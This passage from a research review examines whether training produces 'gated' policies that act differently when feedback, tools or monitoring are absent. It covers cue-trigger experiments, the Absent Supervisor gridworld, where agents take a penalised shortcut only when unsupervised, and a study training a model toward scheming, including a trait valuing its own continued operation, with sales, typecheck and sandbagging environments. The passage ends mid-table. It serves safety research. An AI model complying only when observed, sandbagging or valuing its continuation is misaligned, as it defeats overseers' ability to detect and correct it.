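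| Silent steps so far | Probability that feedback is off, mask fixed per episode | Chance of a message at the next step, mask fixed per episode | Chance of a message at the next step, mask redrawn each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

Redrawing the mask at each call makes it harder to predict, but also gives the policy less reason to prepare for working alone. Suppose the tool always answers when it is on, and the policy can call it three times after a draft. If the mask is redrawn at each call, all three calls fail with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%. Feedback is then so likely to arrive eventually that, in the drafting example, a quick draft earns the most reward. If the mask is instead fixed for the episode and no cue reveals it, the chance of getting no feedback is 30%, which is high enough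 to favour a careful draft. With ten calls per episode, a redrawn mask would withhold all feedback in about six episodes in a million.

*The Bicameral Model* (2026) gives an example of a mask redrawn at each call. The system links two language models through their internal activations, and the second model can call a calculator for the first. During training, the developers decided independently whether to drop each calculator call, and replaced dropped calls with "wait" tokens. Without this dropout, the first model could produce spaces indefinitely when no result came. With it, the model learned to recognise that no answer was coming and continue with its best estimate, as the developers wanted. A policy has to notice that feedback is missing in order to cope without it, so no training method can remove this cue entirely without also removing a useful skill.

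### How training turns a cue into a trigger

Models might read all these cues and ignore them. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning would tie irrelevant text in a prompt to the choice of a tool. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 factual questions, for which web search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, for which running Python code is useful. In each run, they added one tag to either all the factual questions or all the mathematics problems. One tag imitated a source label from a web index, another was the word "REFERENCE" in brackets, and a third was an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. None of the tags affected whether a question needed a tool.

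They then gave the trained model mathematics problems with and without the label. After training in which the web-index label appeared on every factual question, adding it to problems from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, raised the rate of search calls from 0.9% to 40.1%. After training on the same questions without the label, adding it raised the rate by only 1.4 percentage points. Accuracy on these problems was 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without it, so a test that measured only accuracy would have shown little sign of the extra searches.

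Not every tag became a trigger. When the researchers put code-related tags, such as a notebook header, on the mathematics problems, the tags caused little unnecessary use of Python on factual questions. The tags themselves might have been weak triggers, or the cause might have been that the model had made little progress on the mathematics, while its accuracy on the factual questions had risen from about 45% to 75%. To separate these explanations, the researchers swapped the tags. Code-related tags on the factual questions raised searches by at most 3.5 points, and search-related tags on the mathematics problems had no meaningful effect. The strongest triggers thus needed both a tool that the model had learned to use well and a tag whose meaning fitted the tool. A line describing a test runner would meet both conditions for a competent coding model.

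Yang and colleagues also varied how reliably the answer-tag instruction went with factual questions:

| Share of tagged training questions that were factual | Increase in search rate on DeepMath (points) | Increase in search rate on GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect largely disappears between 80% and 70%. This is encouraging for developers who can weaken a cue but can't eliminate it. But the figures come from one tag, one training run per setting and only 30 training steps, and a model trained for longer might learn weaker correlations.

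The 80% figure also does not transfer directly to feedback dropout, because the base rates differ. The two kinds of question were equally common, so an uninformative tag would have appeared on factual questions 50% of the time. With p = 0.3, feedback is on 70% of the time, so even an uninformative cue would coincide with feedback in 70% of cases. At the 80% setting, the tag was four times as common on factual questions as on mathematics problems. A presence cue that is four times as common with feedback as without it would coincide with feedback in about 90% of cases.

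Weaker cues can still help slightly. Suppose a phrase appears in 80% of prompts with feedback and 45% of prompts without it. When the phrase appears, the chance that feedback is off falls from 30% to 19%, just low enough to favour a quick draft in the earlier example. A policy that drafts quickly only when the phrase appears would average 0.744, compared with 0.740 for one that is always careful. Learning to use such a cue improves the average only slightly, which may be why weak correlations had so little effect in the experiment.

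Training data can also create a trigger, without rewards. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) studied how the first words of a response affect the reasoning that follows, mainly in Olmo-3-7B, a model whose training data is public. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic examples of reasoning in the data for the model's mid-training (a late stage of training on text, before fine-tuning). The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of 10 billion tokens and retrained the model from the same checkpoint, with the data in the same order.

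They then began each response with a full stop, two line breaks and the word "Chicken", and let the model continue. The model trained on the original data scored 2.4% on MATH-500, and the model trained on the altered data scored 37.2%. The second model scored 38.3% with the more natural opening "Okay", so the arbitrary word worked almost as well. On one factorisation problem, the first model followed "Chicken" with an invented question about chicken nuggets, while the second solved the problem.

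Removing the old association was harder than creating a new one. "Okay" still worked after the researchers removed it from the mid-training data, probably because the model had already learned the association at an earlier stage. It lost its effect only when they replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in short question-and-answer documents. The model then responded to the opening by writing new questions, and accuracy fell to 0.2%. A policy may therefore still respond to a presence cue that a developer stopped using late in training.

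The same method worked for an instruction in the prompt, which is closer to how most presence cues appear. After the researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the data, accuracy with the instruction "Think duck duck goose" rose from 6% to 17%. Accuracy with "Think step by step" was 15% on the altered data.

Reinforcement learning can build on associations like these. When Wang and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems, the probability that a response began with the "Okay" opening rose from 0.14 to 0.65. The trained and untrained models differed most in their predictions for the first two tokens and largely agreed after that. If feedback dropout works similarly, a gated policy may only need to learn which opening to use after each cue, because the model would already be able to produce the rest of the response.

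None of the openings the researchers tried on Llama-3.1-8B was effective. The models they retrained, Olmo-3-7B and SmolLM3-3B, both had many synthetic reasoning examples in their data, which may make the effect unusually strong. Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph of a response raised accuracy from 38% to between 69 and 71%, but inserting it later lowered accuracy to between 23 and 30%. This experiment and the one on prompt tags show that training can attach behaviour to arbitrary text, which a gated policy requires. They don't demonstrate such a policy, because neither experiment withheld any feedback.

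### Reading a cue and acting on it

A model may follow a cue only some of the time, even when the cue is easy to read. For example, hybrid-thinking models can reason at length in their direct mode. Qwen3-32B was trained on an unambiguous signal that turns thinking off, but in tests reported in *Thinking Inertia* (2026), whether it obeyed depended largely on the type of question. With thinking turned off, it included no explicit reasoning in its answers to yes-or-no questions, but it reasoned in 37% of its answers to multiple-choice questions and in almost all of its answers to open-ended ones.

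A model can also encode information internally without acting on it. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) counted a tool as necessary for a model on a given question if the model failed at least once in ten attempts without it. On arithmetic, the four models they tested called a calculator when they didn't need one, or failed to call it when they did, in 26.5% to 54.0% of cases. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations, to predict whether the tool was necessary. In the two models they traced in detail, the probe was right on most of the questions where the model made an error. Forcing Qwen3-8B to follow the probe cut its error rate on new arithmetic questions from 41.6% to 9.4%. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports a similar gap between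 what agents encode and what they do.

These studies concern whether a model needs a tool, not whether feedback is on, but the same caution applies to probes for the mask. Activations may contain information left over from earlier processing that the model never uses (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) demonstrates this in a small vision model that counts shapes. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count with over 90% accuracy from the parts of the network that represent individual shapes. But when the researchers replaced those activations with ones from an image with a different count, the model's answer stayed the same. In the middle layers, the probe recovered the count poorly, yet the same replacement changed the answer. So neither a successful nor an unsuccessful probe for the mask would establish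 whether a policy is gated.

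## What trained networks do when an input is sometimes missing

Training can tie behaviour to a cue, but training with intermittent help doesn't necessarily produce a gated policy. Experiments that remove an input may instead reveal dependence, which shows up as a no-feedback deficit. A policy can be dependent without being gated. For example, one that never learned to check its own code may write the same careless draft whether or not the prompt lists a test tool. Most of the experiments in this section measure dependence, and few could detect a gate.

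### An early experiment with a map

Work on intermittently missing inputs predates language-model agents. In an early example, Neverova and colleagues trained a gesture-recognition network while randomly dropping input channels. *Privileged Information Dropout in Reinforcement Learning* (Kamienny, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2020) studied an agent that had a map during training but not afterwards. The agent had to cross three linked six-by-six grid rooms and reach a goal within 100 steps. It lost 0.1 points per step and gained 10 at the goal. Its ordinary input was the five-by-five block of squares around it.

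The researchers did not switch the map on and off. They used it to set how much random noise disturbed the agent's ordinary input:

z = h(x) ⊙ ε, with ε drawn from LogNormal(0, h*(x*))

where x is the local view, x* is the map, h and h* are learned networks, and ⊙ multiplies feature by feature. If h* sets the variance at 0.48, the noise multiplies a feature by something between a half and two about two-thirds of the time. A variance near zero leaves the feature almost unchanged. The training objective favours noise, so the agent learns to protect only the features that the task requires, and the map helps it to identify them. For testing, the researchers took the map away and set the noise to zero.

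Without the map, the agent came closer than any alternative to matching an agent that always saw the whole map. It reached the goal from every starting position, while the alternatives failed from the room farthest from the goal. These included an agent that had never had a map, one that had learned to reconstruct the map from its own view, and one that had learned to imitate a map-reading teacher. Training with the map improved the agent's performance without it, rather than making the agent dependent on it.

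Kamienny and colleagues found that the version closest to ordinary dropout performed poorly across starting positions and random seeds. It used the same network but raised the noise on a fixed schedule, from 0 to 1 over 3,000 of the 10,000 training episodes. In this small environment, at least, how the developers phased out the help mattered a great deal.

The researchers also trained simple classifiers to predict the agent's position from its recurrent layer, which carries information from one step to the next. The classifiers always chose the right room when the agent had the map, though they were unsure of the exact square, and sometimes chose the wrong room when it had no map. The network's internal state therefore differed between the two conditions, but this isn't evidence of a gate, because a map ought to change what an agent encodes about its position, and the study did not compare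 how the agent moved with and without it.

### Dependence on help that was always present

*SafeBranch* tests what happens when a critic's advice stays in the prompt throughout training. The agent plans household tasks for a simulated robot, choosing one action at a time from images of the scene. In one task, it should switch off a dusty electric fan before wiping it with a wet paper towel. When the agent did something unsafe, the software rewound the simulation to the step responsible. The critic, GPT-4o, wrote short advice, and the agent tried again with that advice in its prompt. This produced a safe and an unsafe action for the same situation.

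The researchers then trained agents on two versions of the data that were identical except that one kept the advice in the training prompts and the other deleted it. They tried imitation, which makes the safe action more likely, and preference training, which makes it more likely relative to the unsafe action. They also tried imitation followed by preference training. Every agent then attempted the same 32 tasks with no critic.

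| Training | Advice in training prompts | Tasks completed | Tasks completed safely | Safety conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65.6% | 3.1% | 27.3% |
| Imitation | deleted | 59.4% | 21.9% | 42.2% |
| Imitation | kept | 71.4% | 0.0% | 27.0% |
| Preference | deleted | 65.6% | 25.0% | 48.8% |
| Preference | kept | 60.0% | 13.3% | 40.9% |
| Imitation, then preference | deleted | 59.4% | 28.1% | 46.7% |
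| Imitation, then preference | kept | 69.0% | 13.8% | 42.5% |

Under all three methods, agents trained with the advice were less safe without it than agents trained on prompts from which the researchers had deleted it. This no-feedback deficit is evidence of dependence.

With imitation, the agent that trained with the advice was no safer than the untrained one. This may be because each safe action in the data was the agent's own response to the advice, so imitating it with the advice still in the prompt mostly taught the agent to do what it already did. With the advice deleted, the agent had to learn to infer from the scene that the fan was running. This works only if the scene contains enough information, so the researchers discarded pairs in which the safe action depended on facts that only the advice supplied.

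Preference training with the advice present raised safe completions from 3.1% to 13.3% when the advice was absent, so the model's safety depended only partly on the advice in that case.

The numbers are rough because each agent comes from a single training run and was tested on 32 tasks, so one task changes a rate by about three percentage points. Results also changed quickly during training. For the agent trained without the advice, first by imitation and then by preference, the safe-completion rate fell from 28.1% at step 30 to 13.8% at step 70, a drop as large as the gap between keeping and deleting the advice. The researchers chose which step to report using the same 32 tasks. The best support for the finding is that the effect has the same direction under all three training methods.

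Individual runs also suggest that the agent trained with the advice depended on it. On the fan task, the agent proposed wiping the fan while the fan was still running. In one example of its reasoning on this task, it cited "[Step Guidance]" as the reason to switch the fan off, although its prompt contained no guidance.

These results do not show whether the agent was gated, because the researchers never tested the advice-trained agent with a critic present. It might act safely when advised and unsafely otherwise, or it might have learned less about safety in general. Advice does not always make an agent safe. When a GPT-4o critic advised the base model in scenes with an added object, 46 runs ended unsafely. In 34 of them, the critic identified a missing clean-up step, but the agent's new plan still left it out.

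A live critic is still valuable. With GPT-4o checking every step, the base model safely completed 40.6% of the original tasks, compared with 3.1% on its own. The best agent trained without the advice in its prompts reached 28.1% with no critic, a gain about two-thirds as large.

*LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) provides a more complete comparison because it tests each kind of model under each kind of feedback. The agents play ten short text games in a row that share a hidden pattern. In a number-guessing sequence, for example, the agent has to find a number between 1 and 1,000, but the answer is always one of the same three numbers. An agent that notices this can try those three first instead of narrowing down the whole range each time.

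After each game, the agent gets either standard feedback, which reports only how it did, or full feedback, which also reveals the correct answer, even if the agent failed to find it. The researchers trained 12 copies of the model Qwen3-8B, six with each kind of feedback, and tested all of them with both. The scores below are totals over ten games, each worth at most one point.

| Feedback in training | Score with full feedback | Score with standard feedback | Change when feedback is reduced |
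|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 8.940 | 8.431 | −0.509 |
| Standard | 9.044 | 8.895 | −0.149 |

Both groups did worse with less feedback, but the scores of the models trained with full feedback fell more than three times as much. With standard feedback, they scored 0.464 points (about 5%) below the models trained with it. This gap is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

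Training with full feedback brought no clear benefit. Even when full feedback was available in testing, models trained with it scored slightly lower than those trained without it, although the difference is within the margin of error. One possible explanation is that an agent that always receives the answer has less reason to find it during play. An agent with standard feedback that fails a word game may never learn the word, and so loses a clue to the pattern.

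The wording of the prompt had a similar effect. Models trained with a prompt that described the hidden pattern scored 0.36 points higher with that description than with a vague hint that a pattern might exist. Models trained with the hint did about equally well with both prompts.

Mittal and colleagues found modest dependence on richer feedback. They did not test for a gate, and each model saw only one kind of feedback in training, so the mask never varied from episode to episode. In their design, a gate could change a policy's behaviour only from the second game onwards, because the prompt is the same under both kinds of feedback and the first feedback message arrives after the first game.

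The same study shows that withholding an input throughout training can also hurt performance when the input is later present. The researchers trained another set of models on one game at a time, with no record of earlier games, and then tested them on sequences of ten games with the full record in context. On Wordle, their average score fell by 61% between the first game and the last, from about 0.62 to 0.24, while the base model's score rose by 8%. On most of the other games the decline was smaller, and on one the score rose slightly. The agents may have struggled with the longer context rather than with the record itself.

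### Skills that survive when the tools are gone

Some policies keep their skills when they lose tools they had throughout training. *Knowing When to Ask* introduces CARL, a method that teaches models with three and seven billion parameters when to use a search engine or run code. After training, the researchers took the tools away and compared the models with their original versions. The seven-billion-parameter model scored 91.4% on school arithmetic, compared with 91.6% for the original, and 74.3% on a general knowledge test, compared with 74.2%. The smaller model's scores changed by no more than 0.3 points on either test.

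This is evidence against a loss of existing skills, but it is a weak test for dependence on tools. The base model could already solve 97% of the arithmetic problems without tools in at least one of five attempts, so it had little need for them. Matching the base model also doesn't rule out that training with tools made the policy worse without feedback than it would otherwise have been, because a policy trained for the same amount without tools might have outperformed the base model.

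*MLToolBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on tasks where tools help more. The agents improve machine-learning programs and can call diagnostic tools that look for problems such as missing data, unbalanced classes or a faulty configuration. A run succeeds if the agent improves the starting program's result by more than 10%, with a minimum gain of 0.01. The researchers trained two models, first to imitate a stronger model's successful runs and then with reinforcement learning, and made the diagnostics available in both stages. The table gives success rates on 25 tasks similar to those in training, with ten runs per task.

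| Model and stage | Without diagnostics | With diagnostics | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 24.4% | 24.8% | 0.4 |
| 8B, after imitation | 36.8% | 38.4% | 1.6 |
| 8B, after reinforcement learning | 49.2% | 52.4% | 3.2 |
| 35B, before training | 34.4% | 35.6% | 1.2 |
| 35B, after imitation | 39.6% | 44.4% | 4.8 |
| 35B, after reinforcement learning | 51.2% | 69.2% | 18.0 |

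After training with diagnostics, both models were much better at working without them. The larger model's success without diagnostics rose by 16.8 points. Much of what it learned evidently carried over, as also happened when Liao, Dong and colleagues trained models with hints.

Removing the diagnostics also cut the larger model's score by much more after training (18.0 points) than before (1.2 points). The model could have become dependent on the diagnostics, or it could have learned to use them well. The table doesn't show which, because it includes no model given the same reinforcement learning without diagnostics. If such a model scored 51%, there would be no deficit, while a score of 60% would mean a deficit of nine points.

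### When an expected result does not arrive

A gate is easier to see when the prompt says help is available but the help fails, as in the earlier example of a broken test tool. Two of these studies include such tests, although neither was designed to look for a gate.

Yu and colleagues picked one diagnostic result at random from each run, restored the agent's workspace to that moment, and continued with the result hidden. The message kept its usual structure and still showed that the tool had run, but it marked the measurements and conclusions as unavailable. All later tool calls worked normally. In a control condition, they reworded the result without changing the facts.

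Hiding one result cut the larger model's success rate from 69.2% to 54.4%. This 14.8-point drop is nearly as large as the 18.0-point drop when the model had no diagnostics. Rewording the result barely changed the success rate (68.4%), so the model was responding to the content rather than the exact wording.

That is roughly what one would expect from a gated policy. If the agent prepares less carefully when it sees diagnostics on its list, one missing result could hurt its performance almost as much as having no tools. But a policy without a gate could produce the same pattern, because a single measurement may decide whether a run succeeds, and an agent that has no diagnostics from the start can plan to work without them.

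Another comparison favours the simpler explanation that the agent needed the information. The training method scores each tool call by how much more likely it becomes when the model also reads a summary of a working solution. If the average probability per token rises from 0.2 to 0.3, for example, the score is about ln(1.5), or 0.41. High-scoring calls therefore tend to be those that someone who knew the solution would make. Hiding the results of these calls lowered success by 26.1 points, while hiding those of low-scoring calls lowered it by 5.0. If the agent were switching to generally careless work when a result was missing, the drop would not obviously depend on which result was hidden. But the two groups of calls came from different situations and tools, so the comparison does not rule out a gate.

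A model can call tools often without making much use of what they return. A second model in the experiment had the same starting point as the main model, but its reinforcement learning rewarded only the final outcome. It called diagnostics nine times per run on average, compared with 11 for the main model, yet hiding a result lowered its performance by only 1.6 points.

*Knowing When to Ask* reports a similar test with useless search results. The researchers chose 200 questions that the base model had answered correctly at least once in five attempts without tools. They forced the trained model to call a tool and then replaced the tool's output.

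| Tool output | Correct answers, 7B | Correct answers, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Working search result | 85.5% | 77.5% |
| Nothing | 83.0% | 74.0% |
| Passage about something else | 79.5% | 71.5% |
| Garbled text | 78.0% | 69.5% |

The models' scores fell only slightly when a search returned nothing. The larger model lost 2.5 points, or five questions out of 200. Scores fell further when the search returned misleading or garbled text, which suggests that distraction was a bigger problem than missing information. An agent that relied entirely on search whenever the tool was available would probably have lost more points when the results were empty.

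The training method may help explain this. CARL divides each run into segments at the points where the agent calls a tool, reads the result or gives its answer. A critic network, which the policy never reads, estimates the chance of a correct final answer at each of these points. The credit for a segment before the last is the change in that estimate:

A_k = V(s_{k+1}) − V(s_k)

where s_k is the text at the start of segment k and V is the critic's estimate. If a search raises the estimate from 0.4 to 0.7, the search gets a credit of 0.3. The agent then writes a short summary of the result, and the software deletes the original. If the summary leaves out the crucial fact and the estimate falls to 0.5, writing it gets −0.2.

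Training can therefore discourage a useless search or a bad summary even in a run that ends with the right answer. The critic was fairly reliable at detecting bad summaries. Its estimate fell in 62 of the 86 cases where the search had found the answer but the summary lost it. The researchers argue that the agent learns to discard unhelpful output and rely on its existing knowledge instead.

The agent had probably also seen many failed searches during training. It used a simple keyword search engine, and on a set of difficult questions outside its training data, irrelevant results accounted for 48% of the larger model's remaining errors. An unreliable tool is a kind of natural dropout, but unlike a random mask, it fails more often on some questions than on others, and the policy can learn which questions those are.

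CARL produces a policy that switches between answering alone and using a tool, depending on the question. The seven-billion-parameter model used a tool 38.6% of the time on questions that the base model could sometimes answer alone, and 97.8% of the time on questions that the base model had failed in all five attempts. The policy sensibly bases this choice on whether help is needed, not on whether it is available.

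The test with useless results used only questions that the model had a fair chance of answering from memory, where losing the tool should matter least, so it is weak evidence about the harder questions. It also lacked a run of the same 200 questions with no tool in the prompt. If the model had scored 88% without the tool and 83% after an empty result, the five-point gap would have suggested that the tool's presence made it less careful. Without that comparison, the results show little dependence on the tool for these questions, but they do not test gating.

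### What happens when tools drop out at random

None of the training runs described so far withheld help at random, with the partial exception of the fixed noise schedule in the map experiment. In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues removed a random 20% of the diagnostic tools at the start of each reinforcement learning run and kept them unavailable until the run ended. They then tested the resulting models with every tool present.

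| Model | Tasks | Without dropout in training | With dropout in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Similar to training | 52.4% | 50.0% |
| 8B | New data sources or targets | 36.0% | 31.0% |
| 35B | Similar to training | 69.2% | 58.0% |
| 35B | New data sources or targets | 48.0% | 36.0% |

Dropout lowered success in all four comparisons. For the smaller model on familiar kinds of task, the difference was six runs out of 250, which could easily be chance. For the larger model, it was 28 runs out of 250. Three training runs without dropout averaged 68.7%, so the higher success rate without dropout was not due to chance.

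On the new tasks, the larger model succeeded in 41% of runs after imitation and before any reinforcement learning. It succeeded in 36% after reinforcement learning with dropout and 48% after reinforcement learning without it. With only 100 runs per condition, the decline with dropout is uncertain, but there is no sign that dropout helped the model to generalise.

As with the travel-planning agents of Wu, Sun and colleagues, withholding lowered performance when everything worked. A developer might accept that in exchange for an agent that copes when tools fail, but neither experiment measured whether withholding produces one. Yu and colleagues point out that they tested incomplete access during training, not robustness to missing tools afterwards.

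There are several possible reasons for the loss. The agent had less practice with each tool, and it may have learned to avoid strategies that relied on any one of them. It was also tested with every tool available, which was unusual for it. If every run during reinforcement learning lacked exactly a fifth of the tools, the agent never saw a complete set. Even if each tool had an independent 20% chance of being removed, a list of ten tools would be complete in only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of runs. A policy that responds to which tools it can use might therefore behave differently in the test because none were missing.

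This form of dropout is also much milder than withholding all feedback. The agent always kept most of its diagnostics and the ordinary tools for editing files and running code, and it could often replace a missing check with another. It never had to work without diagnostics, so a policy could do well in every training run by relying on whichever tools remained.

### The combination that is missing

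To find out whether feedback dropout produces a gated policy, an experiment needs to withhold feedback at random during training. It then needs to test the policy both when its inputs show that feedback is absent and when they indicate that feedback will come but it doesn't. Each of these studies includes some of those elements.

| Experiment | Help withheld at random in training | Tested with no help on offer | Tested with expected help missing |
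|---|---|---|---|
| Kamienny and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| *SafeBranch* | No | Yes | No |
| Mittal and colleagues | No | Reduced help only | No |
| Yu and colleagues, main models | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yu and colleagues, tool dropout | Yes, 20% of diagnostics | No | No |
| *Knowing When to Ask* | No | Yes | Yes |

None of them has all three, and none compares the policy's first draft or action with and without a promise of feedback in the prompt. That comparison would be the most direct test for a gate.

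There may be no published experiment that randomly withholds a verifier's output from a reasoning model and then checks whether the model has learned to switch. *The Bicameral Model* does something similar by randomly dropping calculator calls, but carrying on without a result would not show switching, because a robust policy could learn to do that as well as a gated one.

The results so far therefore do not show what random withholding would do to a policy that has become dependent on feedback. *SafeBranch* either kept the advice in all the relevant training prompts or deleted it from all of them. Deleting it from a random half would be feedback dropout. The agent might then learn to check for hazards in every situation. It might instead learn to check only when its prompt contains no advice, and it would look just as safe in a test without a critic. Researchers have looked for this kind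 of switch more directly in models that receive cues about monitoring.

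## Policies that comply only when they are monitored

Some experiments related to feedback dropout vary whether anyone checks and scores the policy's behaviour, rather than what the policy can observe while it works. A policy that can detect monitoring may follow a rule when breaking it would reduce its reward and ignore the rule otherwise. This is the same kind of gate, with a sign of monitoring as the cue.

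### Scores for only some episodes

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a training problem called semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its score in only a small share of episodes or time steps, but the developer cares about its performance in all of them. One example is a cleaning robot whose owner can rarely inspect its work thoroughly because doing so would take hours.

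The simplest learner updates on the scored episodes and discards the rest. Good behaviour carries over to the unscored episodes as long as the agent can't tell them apart from the scored ones. If a cue marks the scored episodes, the agent can follow one policy, π_s, when it sees the cue and another, π_u, when it doesn't. Training then maximises J_s(π_s), the objective on scored episodes, which doesn't depend on π_u.

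Amodei and colleagues suggested training a second model to predict the score and using its predictions in the unscored episodes. The objective then depends on π_u again, but the agent's behaviour in those episodes can only be as good as the predictions.

### The Absent Supervisor gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a small game built around a similar problem. An agent moves one square at a time across a grid towards a goal worth 50 points, and loses 1 point per move. The short route crosses a yellow square, and a longer route avoids it. At the start of each episode, the software includes a supervisor with probability 50%, and the agent can see whether one is present. The agent loses 30 points for stepping on the yellow square if the supervisor is present, and nothing otherwise. The designers want the agent to take the long route every time.

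In this game, episodes without a supervisor still produce a score, but the score omits the punishment, so training directly rewards the gate. Suppose the short route takes 8 moves and the long one takes 12. The last column shows a second score, hidden from the agent, which deducts 30 points for every crossing whether or not the supervisor is there.

| Policy | Supervisor present | Supervisor absent | Average observed score | Average hidden score |
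|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always long route | 38 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| Always short route | 12 | 42 | 27 | 12 |
| Gated (short route only when unsupervised) | 38 | 42 | 40 | 25 |

The gated policy scores only 2 points higher than the safe one on the observed score, and 13 points lower on the hidden score. Supervising more often would shrink the gated policy's advantage but not remove it.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps. They ran each with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Both agents learned to take the short route when the supervisor was absent, which gave them a high observed score but a low hidden score. The researchers compare this to diesel cars that ran differently when they detected an emissions test.

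These agents were small networks that learned the game from scratch, and nothing in their training penalised the shortcut in unsupervised episodes. The experiment shows that ordinary reinforcement learning teaches agents to switch behaviour according to the cue when doing so increases reward. It is harder to establish whether this switching can also develop when it earns no extra reward, but that question is more relevant to cases where training never includes a mismatch between the cue and what follows.

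### Language models in the same game

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the game to text. They first tested four models for 100 episodes each, without training them on the game. The prompt included the grid and the available moves but did not describe the goal, the rewards or the yellow square.

| Model | Observed score | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.81 | 0.41 |
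| GPT-5-mini | 28.09 | 13.39 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.49 | 5.39 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.80 | 12.30 |

All four preferred the short route whether or not the supervisor was present. This is a failure without a gate. The difference between the two scores does not measure gating, because both come from the same episodes and differ only in the punishments that an absent supervisor did not impose. With a supervisor in half the episodes, the expected difference is

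observed − hidden = 0.5 × 30 × c = 15c

where c is the average number of crossings in an episode without a supervisor. For GPT-5-mini the difference is 14.70, so c is about 0.98, or roughly one crossing per unsupervised episode. A gated policy would produce the same difference. What separates the two is the level of the observed score: GPT-5-mini's 28.09 is close to the 27 in the example for a policy that always takes the short route, and far below the gated policy's 40.

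The prompts left out the rule, so these results give little evidence about whether the models would knowingly break it. But they show why a poor hidden score is not enough to identify a gate.

Çağatan and Zhao then used GRPO to train four Qwen2.5 models (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) on the observed score. Before training, all four scored near the bottom, with no comparable difference between their observed and hidden scores. Training raised the observed score of the two smallest models, while their hidden score stayed near zero. Two of three runs with the seven-billion-parameter model reached an observed score of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10, and the third stalled. The largest model reached about 40 on the observed score and 25 on the hidden score.

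The difference is about 15 points for both of the larger models, so both crossed the yellow square in nearly every unsupervised episode. But they probably behaved differently under supervision. A policy that always crosses loses an average of 15 points to punishment, so it can't average more than 35 however short the route is. The largest model averaged 40, so it must have avoided the square in many supervised episodes. Its scores match those of the gated policy in the example, while the seven-billion-parameter model's scores are close to those of the policy that always takes the short route.

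This reading goes beyond the paper, which does not report routes separately for the two conditions. The scores are approximate, and the researchers stopped the largest model's runs before they fully converged, to save computing costs. If the reading is right, the more capable model got a better hidden score by becoming gated, and a developer looking only at that improvement would miss the change.

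Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failure to poor exploration, saying that the models find the short route immediately and never try the alternative. They tried prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer record of past moves, a bonus for varied output and a training method that assigns credit to individual steps, but none produced the safe policy. Poor exploration can explain why a model keeps crossing the square under supervision, where the detour would earn more, but not why it crosses without a supervisor, where the short route earns more. Perfect exploration would therefore lead to the gated policy.

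### A gate that earns no extra reward

*Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can learn to scheme when training does not favour it. A scheming model complies when it believes it is overseen and pursues its own goals when it believes it is not. Earlier experiments often trained models on examples of scheming or described in the prompt the conflict between the model's goals and its overseers' goals. The researchers wanted scheming to arise from more ordinary training.

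They started with Kimi K2.6, a model with openly available weights, and tried to give it four traits:

- It aims to provide as much help as possible to all users over time, and values its own continued operation only because that allows it to help more people.
- It treats rules as facts with reasons and consequences, and does not follow them for their own sake.
- It acts on realistic probabilities instead of worst cases.
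- It can recognise signs that someone is monitoring it.

The first three traits came mainly from 11,298 synthetic documents, none of which mentioned monitoring of the model. The researchers then trained the model on 718 examples of an agent at work, 100 of which taught it what signs of oversight mean. Most of these 100 came in pairs with identical actions, one with monitoring and one without, so that the model would not learn to act differently when unobserved. They checked the first, second and fourth traits afterwards but did not measure the third.

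Reinforcement learning followed in three separate environments, each with a company policy that requires the model to serve some users worse. In the sales environment, the model must steer customers to a paid plan even though the free one suits them. In the typecheck environment, a coding agent must fix certain errors for paying users, but for free users it must skip the check that detects those errors. In the sandbag environment, the model must pass questions about biology and cybersecurity to a weaker model instead of answering them. Compliance means following the company policy, so a model that doesn't comply is more helpful to the user.

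The workspace contains information about whether a reviewer is present, and the model decides whether to read it. According to the policy document, the company may stop using the model if a review finds a violation.

A reviewer monitored every training episode. In the sales environment, an episode scored 1 if the model opened the checkout for the paid plan and 0 otherwise. A policy that always complies and one that complies only when it finds a reviewer would both open the paid checkout and score 1 in every training episode, so no update based on those scores can favour one over the other. The two policies differ only in unmonitored episodes, where the model's behaviour depends on how its training generalises.

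The researchers trained for 20 steps in each environment, with 128 attempts per step and four random seeds. They chose which version of the model to analyse using a rule that ended training once monitored compliance stopped improving. The rule ignored unmonitored behaviour, as a developer without unmonitored tests would have to.

The researchers measured the oversight flip, which is a model's compliance rate when it is monitored minus its rate when it is unmonitored. A model that complies in 97% of monitored episodes and 2% of unmonitored ones has a flip of 0.95. The table gives averages over the four seeds. The last column comes from smaller evaluations that they ran during training.

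| Environment | Compliance before reinforcement learning, monitored / unmonitored | Flip before | Flip at the stopping point | Flip at step 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
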